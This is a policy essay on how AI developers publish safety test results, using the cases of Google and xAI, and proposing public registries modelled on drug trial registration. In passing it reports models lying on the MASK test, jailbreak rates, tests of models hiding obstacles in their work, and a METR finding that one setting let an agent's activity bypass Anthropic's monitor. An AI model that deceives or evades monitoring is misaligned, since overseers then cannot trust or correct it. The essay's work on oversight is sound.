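If developers publish only how often their models give harmful answers, they can improve the figure by having the models refuse nurses who ask about overdoses, or users who want to talk about suicide. Surgeons can similarly improve their results by declining difficult patients. Dranove and colleagues could detect this because they also followed patients whom surgeons hadn't chosen. To detect it in AI, someone other than the developer would need to choose the test requests and include many harmless ones.

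The restaurant evidence on customers is harder to apply to AI. In Los Angeles, county inspectors gave every restaurant the same kind of test, and restaurants displayed their grades in the window. AI developers mostly design their own tests, and few customers read the results. Diners can also switch restaurants more easily than a company can replace a model it has built its software around, because the company has to adapt and retest everything first.

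Other routes may work better in AI than in restaurants. Los Angeles County had around 20,000 restaurants, far more than journalists could follow, while only a few companies make frontier models. Staff at these companies move between firms and comment publicly on each other's work.

There is also reason to be cautious about the hospital figure, because for nearly 15 years nobody re-examined whether it was valid. Ho and colleagues found that nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grading since the original study, and that the figure was cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified. The evidence on AI is much weaker than Jin and Leslie's. So far it consists of a few companies that faced criticism and later published more.

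### Google after Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later released a brief card, and in late June it appeared to publish a longer report, according to Fortune (2025).

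On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, an open letter in which UK parliamentarians accused Google of failing to honour its commitments. The letter's page lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties. One of the letter's requests was that Google clearly define "deployment". This was sensible because a company that promises to report on a model when it deploys it can delay the report by calling the release an experiment.

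The parliamentarians' letter can't have caused the June report, because it came out two months later. The press criticism in April came before the report and may have hurried Google. But Google may have planned all along to publish results once the model was no longer experimental.

Embarrassment probably works less well when several companies have done the same thing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in the same month that Fortune criticised Google, and Fortune described Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's.

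By late 2026 Google was publishing far more, including a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The change fits the theory that criticism works, but in the meantime Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 had taken effect, and the models had become much more capable, which Google gave as a reason for publishing more. Even if the criticism in 2025 was entirely responsible for the increase, a longer report doesn't show that Argon is any safer than it would otherwise have been.

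### xAI after Grok 4

xAI received similar criticism that summer. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out, Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI. Researchers at rival companies joined in, according to Futurism. Boaz Barak of OpenAI listed the companies that customarily publish system cards, including China's DeepSeek, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's conduct "reckless".

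xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, more than a month after the launch. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) stated that the company had tested a cheaper model before releasing it. xAI (2025) published a card for Grok 4.1 in November, and xAI (2026) published one for Grok 4.20 the following April. This looks like a company that had learned its lesson.

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and the newsletter handyai noted in *Model Drop* that it had no model card. The card is dated 14 July, six days later. xAI says in it that the card's main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations. SB 53 already required a report at release for any model above the law's compute threshold, though xAI could have met that requirement with a different document.

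xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day of the model's release. Five days later xAI corrected several of its results, including those on self-harm and lying. It was right to correct them and to list the corrections, but people who chose a model in the first few days had the wrong figures.

The law is again a competing explanation. Longterm Wiki's *xAI* describes the company's current safety framework as published to comply with California law. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published under xAI's trading name, SpaceXAI, also covers Grok 4.6 and follows a format for the European market. California's SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI published its first cards in 2025, so it can't fully explain them. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the month of the Grok 4 card. Because embarrassment and regulation came at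 almost the same time, the dates alone can't separate their effects.

### Responses to weak scores

Publishing more is one change in conduct, and fixing a weakness after a bad result is another. There is less evidence of fixes.

In one case a developer published a bad score and released the model anyway. In the summer of 2025, xAI adopted a policy that capped how often a model could lie at 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest. About a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued in the model card that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The published score let outsiders see that xAI had exceeded its own limit.

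xAI used a modified version of MASK to measure how often Grok 4.20 lies. The modification may have improved the test, but a lower rate would be good evidence of a more honest model only if xAI had also run the older models on the same version.

xAI's score on the refusal benchmark HELM AIR, which nearly doubled between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, fits the optimistic view better. xAI may have been responding to the low score, which the Future of Life Institute had published. It may equally have been responding to the public anger over sexual images that people made with Grok, or to the prospect of regulation. The questions might also have ended up in the training data. And FAR.AI still found Grok 4.5 easy to jailbreak.

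FAR.AI warned the companies privately before it published, so if xAI fixed those weaknesses, outsiders wouldn't know whether the private warning alone would have been enough. Researchers could test this by privately warning developers about many minor weaknesses, announcing publication dates for a random half of them, and comparing how quickly the developers fixed each half.

Some of the clearest changes in how developers acted came from testing rather than publication. OpenAI's own tests led it to adjust GPT-6.2's refusals and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it could have done both without publishing anything. Supporters of publication can reply that a developer has more reason to run such tests and act on them if it knows the public will see the results. This is plausible, but the two cases don't show it, because OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack and the threat of legal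 action.

### How publication could backfire

A developer that publishes its results can lose buyers to a less safe rival that doesn't. In the earlier example, suppose a developer that scores 40 publishes its result and a rival that scores 10 stays silent. A buyer who doesn't consider why the rival is silent assumes it scores 50 and chooses the more dangerous product. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many people would make this mistake.

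Requiring every developer to publish is the usual answer to the concern that candour puts a developer at a disadvantage. Los Angeles provides limited evidence on this, because some of its cities let restaurants choose whether to display their hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene between compulsory and voluntary display. But the restaurants that could choose already had an official grade in a standard format and may have expected display to become compulsory soon, pressures that a developer doesn't face when publishing is optional.

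Requiring developers to publish every result gives them a reason to run fewer tests or choose ones that their models will pass. A rule could reduce this problem by listing the subjects that developers must test, but it would be harder to make sure that they test them thoroughly. OpenAI's recent system cards are mildly encouraging, since the company added a test of whether models conceal obstacles in their work and then published poor results from it. But OpenAI did this voluntarily, and a company that publishes only because it has to may behave differently.

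Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer elsewhere. Testers can prevent some of this by keeping their questions private, as Gray Swan does.

A good score can create false confidence. In its model card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported that the version that reasons before answering complied with 7% of harmful chat requests, but with only 2% when the user added a jailbreak. A jailbreak should make a model more likely to comply, so the attacks were probably weak or similar to ones used in the model's training. Two months later, outside researchers tested a related model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that only about 46% of its answers were safe under attack. They used a different version and different prompts, so xAI's figures may be accurate for its own test. But a customer who took the 2% as a measure of resistance to skilled attackers would have been far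 too confident.

Without published figures, that customer might have trusted Grok anyway because it came from a well-known company. The xAI card also included an unflattering result. In a test of agents, the reasoning version complied with 14% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the version that answers immediately. A customer who wanted to build an agent could have chosen differently because of this result.

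Confidential reporting would avoid some of these problems. A developer would lose no customers by admitting a weakness to a regulator, and would have less reason to train for a public ranking, but it might also have less reason to improve. The blog Healthcare Economist (2012) drew on two studies to argue that surgical report cards improved quality, and made surgeons more selective about patients, only when the public could see them. An AI regulator that could delay a release would have much more influence over a developer than a private report card has over a surgeon, so confidential results could work better in AI than in surgery, provided the regulator was willing to use that power.

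## How would a public registry work, and what would it leave out?

A public registry would hold one record for each model, in a fixed format. A customer who looked up GPT-6 Luna would find all its results in date order, instead of searching three of OpenAI's documents.

A fixed format also makes omissions visible. Anybody who opens a record can see which fields are empty, whereas a system card that a developer never wrote leaves no trace. When a developer corrects a score, as OpenAI did with Astra's health results, the record can show the old and new figures along with the reason for the change. A standard format does not improve the tests themselves, since developers can also use it to report bad tests.

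### Registries of models and registries of results

Some proposed registries would list models but might not include test results. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that the public couldn't see who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI. They wanted governments to start by collecting basic information through a simple registration process.

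Even a registry that only lists names has uses. When a company incorporates, it names someone to receive legal papers, so a person it harms knows whom to sue. But a list of names can't help a school choose between two chatbots.

A year later Hadfield helped write a much fuller proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that national governments run registries of frontier models and that developers register each model before deployment. The record would include the model's size, training compute, training data, security and functions, along with the method and results of any evaluations the developer had run. Developers would recheck their entries twice a year. A developer that didn't comply would pay a percentage of its turnover as a fine, and businesses using a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered.

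This registry would include results as well as models, but it would mainly serve governments. McKernon and colleagues want it to be "pragmatically confidential", and they don't propose any compulsory tests, so a developer that ran no tests would have no results to report. To save effort, they would also let developers group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable model on each important measure. This makes sense for tracking dangerous capabilities, but it could leave out a cheap model with weak refusals, such as GPT-6 Luna.

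Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, which points away from model registries. This is a reasonable way to decide who has duties, but it doesn't settle what those duties should be. A law that applies only to large companies could still require each of them to file a record for every model it sells.

### Three databases that already exist

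The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, runs Evaluation Cards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as a reporting layer over results that others have already published.

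| Database | Who runs it | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | European Commission, with member states | Each system's provider, purpose, status and declaration that it meets the rules | Test scores, and general-purpose models as such |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Capability and safety scores for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control | Everyday harms, and developers' private results |
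| Evaluation Cards | EvalEval Coalition | More than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks | Unpublished results, test plans, and most of the settings used |

The EU database is the only one of the three required by law, and it contains the least information about safety. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The EU AI Act separately requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but that list doesn't include their evaluation results. China's public lists of approved AI services also leave out results.

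Concordia AI's platform covered 15 developers when it launched, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year by 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Individual test results are more useful to a buyer than the index. On one test of harmful biology requests, 40% of models refused more than four fifths of the requests, but on another only 15% did. A record that gave only a single rating for a model's "biology safeguards" would hide how much the rating depends on the test.

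Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* dates the platform's second version to July 2026, and an August update reports that risk indices had risen severalfold. Readers of any long-running database need to know whether such a rise comes from changes in the models or in how the organisation measures them.

Evaluation Cards comes closest to a public registry of results. It draws on Every Eval Ever, a shared format and repository for test results that launched in February 2026. The software first groups results that belong together, because sources may use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then links each score to a specific part of a test, shows who reported it, and flags missing settings, poor documentation, and disagreements between sources. The site offers a technical view and a plain-language view, and it doesn't award grades.

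Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers had filled in none of the basic settings and the outsiders had filled in 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to compare it with.

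The project's warning about disagreements is cruder than its other checks because it flags any scores that differ by more than 5%, whatever the sample size. If a model gets 80% of questions right on average, two separate samples of 100 questions will give scores more than five points apart by chance about a third of the time. A warning is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that somebody made a mistake.

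A larger weakness is that Evaluation Cards can only collect what people publish. It gathers results from testing software, leaderboards and contributors, so a figure deep inside a system card may be missing unless someone enters it. If a developer runs a test and keeps it private, the site shows no empty field, because nobody outside knows the test took place. The site does have a field for a link to a plan filed before testing began, but it was blank for every benchmark when Reuel and colleagues checked.

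### What medicine did about missing trials

Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published evidence on 12 antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 74 trials of those drugs. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, but the FDA considered 51% positive. Most of the trials the FDA did not consider positive were either unpublished or published in a way that made them look successful.

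Trial registration addresses this by creating a public record before anyone knows the result. The researchers state which treatment they will test, on how many patients, and which outcome will count as success. If the results never appear, everyone can see that they are missing. If the researchers planned to measure deaths but later report success in lowering blood pressure, readers can compare that report with the original plan.

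The US National Library of Medicine opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers ignored it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled. The number of registered trials rose by 73% between May and October 2005, around the time the policy took effect. The journals had no legal power over researchers, but researchers wanted to publish in them. Large buyers and cloud companies could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to use or host unregistered models, which is close to McKernon and colleagues' idea of making business users check that a model is registered.

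A 2007 US law required sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the law and its later regulations. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and for only 41% on time. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government hadn't collected any when the study came out in 2020. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021.

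A registry can evidently become a normal part of research even when a large share of its users miss the deadline. The trials' 64% reporting rate is still far higher than the 3.6% of Chinese model releases with a published safety result, though the comparison is loose because the trials were legally required to report.

Registration may also have changed what researchers claimed. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when registration became usual, only 2 of 25 did. Treatments may have become harder to improve on, so registration can't explain the whole change. But the size of the drop suggests that some earlier successes depended on researchers choosing the main outcome after seeing the results.

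### Why AI models are harder to register

A public registry for AI would have to require results by the day of release. A developer may change a chatbot's weights, filters or instructions several times in a month, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial. With a one-year deadline, results could be due after customers have moved on to another model.

An AI model is also much easier to test in secret than a drug. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, so many people know that it happened. A developer can run a safety test overnight on its own computers, see the score, and register the plan the next morning as if the test had not yet been run. It may also test dozens of unfinished versions during training, and few people would want a public record of each one.

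A registry could partly solve this by attaching the plan to a product line instead of one set of weights. The developer would file the plan before its final round of testing, and every later version would inherit it until the developer publicly changed it. The registry could also set a core list of subjects that every plan must cover, so that a developer couldn't leave out self-harm after seeing a bad score. Someone with access to the developer's logs would still have to check that it hadn't run the test before filing the plan.

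In other ways, a registry would be easier to run for AI evaluations than for drug trials. A model produces its answers within hours, so a developer has little excuse for posting the results a year late. Outsiders can also often repeat a test on the released product, which takes far less time than rerunning a drug trial.

### One record, filled in

The record below is for an invented model, Heron 3 Mini, from an invented company, Larkfield.

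| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Heron 3 Mini, version of 4 November 2026; replaces the version of 12 September; smaller relative of Heron 3 |
| Configuration | Default system prompt, standard filters, medium reasoning effort and no tools, except where a result states otherwise |
| Tests planned, filed 20 October | A: 1,000 harmful requests. B: 500 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. C: 40 hours of expert jailbreaking. D: 200 virology questions, with a danger threshold of 50%. E: 300 agent tasks with forbidden shortcuts |
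| Tests run | A, B, C and D. Larkfield did not run E because the agent tools were unfinished |
| Result A | Complied with 31 of 1,000, or 3.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 4.4%) |
| Result B | Refused 24 of 500, or 4.8% (3.2% to 7.0%) |
| Result C | One universal jailbreak, after 19 hours; Larkfield changed the filter, and the same attack then failed |
| Result D | 82 of 200 correct, or 41% (34% to 48%), with safeguards off |
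| Evaluator | Larkfield for A and B; an outside firm for C; a government institute for D |
| Items withheld | The jailbreak method, because variants may still work. The virology questions, because of the danger and so that developers can't train on them. The institute has confirmed the second reason |
| Next update | New weights, a changed filter or system prompt, the first release with tools, or another confirmed universal jailbreak; otherwise a check after six months |
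| History | 9 November: Larkfield corrected result B from 22 refusals to 24 after finding a grading error |

A company that wants an assistant to handle its email can see from E that nobody has tested Heron for that job. Larkfield could have left agents out of an ordinary system card, but because it filed a plan, it has to account for the missing test.

A registry should make developers explain each blank field by stating whether they never ran the test, ran it and kept the score private, or thought it irrelevant. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their short reporting form for three models, they entered "N.A." wherever they couldn't find information, so readers can't tell which reason applies. Requiring a reason would make it much harder for a developer with a bad result to pass as one that had never tested.

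Readers also need context to interpret the virology score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation, or safeguards that got in the way. The entry states that the safeguards were off, which rules out the third explanation. A full record would also link to a description of how the institute prompted the model. The upper end of the score's interval is only two points below the threshold.

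Heron's record would still lack results on flattery and on long conversations with suicidal users. It also can't cover a fault that nobody anticipated, and a customer who changes the system prompt will be using a configuration that Larkfield never tested. The record would be more useful if it linked to a form for reporting errors, with a named team and a deadline for replies, as Dhar and colleagues recommend for their own cards.

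### Who would run it, and who would pay

McKernon and colleagues want governments to run registries directly, with little outsourcing. A government can compel a developer to file and fine it for refusing. But it can also close the registry after an election or treat a national champion leniently. A coalition of researchers is freer to publish embarrassing results but has to accept whatever developers choose to share.

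A sensible compromise would be for a public body to control the records and deadlines while independent testers supply some of the results. The data should be free to copy so that the registry could survive a change of government. Evaluation Cards already releases its code and lets other organisations run their own versions. National registries would need to use the same identifiers and core fields, or developers would have to file the same result in several formats.

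The clerical work would be manageable, since even the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis studied together released only about 150 models a year. Checking test results would cost far more than storing them. Large developers could pay a fee based on revenue into a common fund, which the registry could use to hire testers. This would address a weakness of the present system, in which a tester can depend on a particular developer for its next contract.

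A start-up with ten employees can't afford 40 hours of expert attacks on every release. It could file the identifier, the configuration, and the results of a few automated tests that the registry runs for free, and mark the other tests as not run. Dhar and colleagues also warn against requiring tests that need an unreasonable amount of computing. But small companies can't be completely exempt. If a small company's model scores well on the free virology test, somebody needs to run the expensive tests, and the common fund should pay for them.

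Open-weight developers could meet most of the same requirements on release day, since they know what they are releasing. They would file results for the original model with and without its safeguards. A company that sells an altered copy would file its own record with a link to the original. A hobbyist who uploads an experimental version probably shouldn't have to file, though the site that hosts it could show which registered model it came from.

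### Reasons to withhold something

A registry designed to help customers compare models would also help attackers compare them. The risk is most serious in biology, where publishing hard laboratory questions with correct answers could help someone who is stuck while trying to grow a virus. A score alone wouldn't provide that help, but it can show which model is worth trying to jailbreak.

For dangerous capabilities, the usual compromise is to publish a conclusion without the details. The developer states the threshold and whether the model crossed it, and an outside body that has read the full file confirms the conclusion. Readers can't check the reasoning, but most people with a legitimate need for details about pathogens could get them through a vetted channel.

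Hacking results differ from biological ones because defenders need them urgently. If a model can exploit a common browser flaw, the companies that run the software should learn about it before the public does. They can often fix the flaw, whereas nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a month.

A public ranking of how well models resist jailbreaks would show attackers which model is easiest to break. Leaving out the models' names, as the UK AI Security Institute did, makes the results useless to buyers. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the weakness would remove most of the danger and still let the registry name the model.

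Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose an independent clearinghouse to manage the delay. Researchers would send it their jailbreaks, and it would grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. After a limited period for repairs, the researcher could publish an account of the work. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people had broken each model, how severe the jailbreaks were, and how long the developer took to fix them. Software security already works this way. The CERT Coordination Center, based at an American university, has taken reports of flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988.

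Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, among AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks forbade researchers to publish without consent. Anthropic's terms applied even to jailbreaks it had already fixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both men work in this field, and one runs FAR.AI, which would gain influence from such a system. But the terms they quote are hard to defend on safety grounds, because once a fix works, secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation.

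Anthropic later opened a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks that anyone could join without a confidentiality agreement. It did so after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. This suggests developers can change their terms quickly under pressure.

Delaying publication helps only if the developer can fix the weakness. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. For an open-weight model, no fix reaches the copies people have already downloaded. The embargo therefore needs an end date, after which the registry could disclose that the weakness exists and remains unfixed, but not how to exploit it.

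A registry could publish a few sample test questions and keep the rest secret so that developers can't train on them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a question. When the set is retired and released, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the one the testers used.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold how a developer trained a model or built a filter, but a poor reason to withhold how often the filter failed. Several items on McKernon and colleagues' list, such as architecture and training data, could go into a confidential file without making the safety results harder to understand. If a developer claimed that a failure rate was a trade secret, the registry should ask how a competitor could use it.

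Developers may also worry more about lawsuits than about competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A public registry increases that risk for a candid developer. Requiring a core set of tests would help, because a company couldn't protect itself by choosing not to run them. Legislators could go further and prevent courts from treating a filed result as proof of negligence on its own, but people harmed by a model would have some reason to object.

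### Evaluators inside the company

A developer that can't safely publish its evidence can let an outsider read it on the premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually on the company's computers and in its offices. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses in the United States already have resident inspectors.

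In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitor entirely. METR considered some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another fault within a day. A test through the public product would have been unlikely to find either fault.

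Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication:

| Level | What the public learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the review took place | Any basis for outside pressure |
| A statement that it occurred | The developer, purpose and dates | What the evaluators found |
| A summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Most of the supporting evidence |
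| A detailed report | The above, with methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | Narrow redactions for security, secrecy or law |

The second level may be worse than the first for a casual reader, who could take "METR reviewed this company" as an endorsement. The third is probably enough for most customers, provided the evaluators decide what goes into it. But some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the report and disclose only that a review took place. A developer with bad findings could then drop from the third or fourth level to the second, and the public would see full reports mostly from companies that did well.

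Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could ask for narrow redactions, but could not ask to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Existing practice falls short of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a detailed account of their investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond the review's scope and terms.

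Embedded evaluators can't replace a registry. The paper is mainly about how companies use AI internally, and a parent couldn't use a quarterly report on a company's monitoring to find out how its cheapest chatbot handles self-harm. But evaluators could compare the developer's internal test logs with the plans and results in its public records, which outsiders can't do. A statement in Heron's record that an embedded evaluator found no unreported tests would be more useful than several extra benchmarks.

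Access like this has drawbacks. Evaluators may learn valuable secrets, and a developer may hesitate to hand over documents that a court could later demand. Evaluators who spend months in the same office can also become reluctant to criticise colleagues. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, having people outside the office review the findings, and making evaluators wait before taking a job with the developer or a rival. Rotation may be hard to arrange because there are so few qualified evaluators.

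### Whether a confidential file is enough

Someone could accept all these compromises and still ask why the public needs a record at all. Government officials can read the dangerous details, compare every developer, and in some countries delay a release or impose a fine. Developers may also tell officials more when they aren't worried about headlines. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. An earlier Anthropic policy reviewed by Stelling and colleagues committed the company to publishing summaries, reporting more fully to its board, and notifying the government if a model needed stronger protections.

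This view is right about the details of weapons tests, since reading the virology questions may help a vetted official a lot but wouldn't help a parent.

The case for showing test results only to a regulator is much weaker when the results are ordinary. The FDA had the files on all 74 antidepressant trials, but doctors relied on journals in which nearly every trial looked positive. The FDA may have done its job, which was to decide whether a drug could be sold, but doctors had to choose which drug to give each patient. An AI regulator could likewise conclude that two chatbots are safe enough to sell, even if one fails suicidal users four times as often as the other.

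Confidential reporting also limits who can find mistakes. Reed and colleagues argue that detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. Outsiders have already found several mistakes and gaps in published results. If those results had been confidential, a small government team might have caught them all, but nobody outside the team would know whether it had.

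The public also can't tell whether a regulator acted on a bad result or just filed it. A minimal public record could fix that without exposing the evidence. It would list the model, the subject of the test, the date officials received the full result, and whether they required any change before release.
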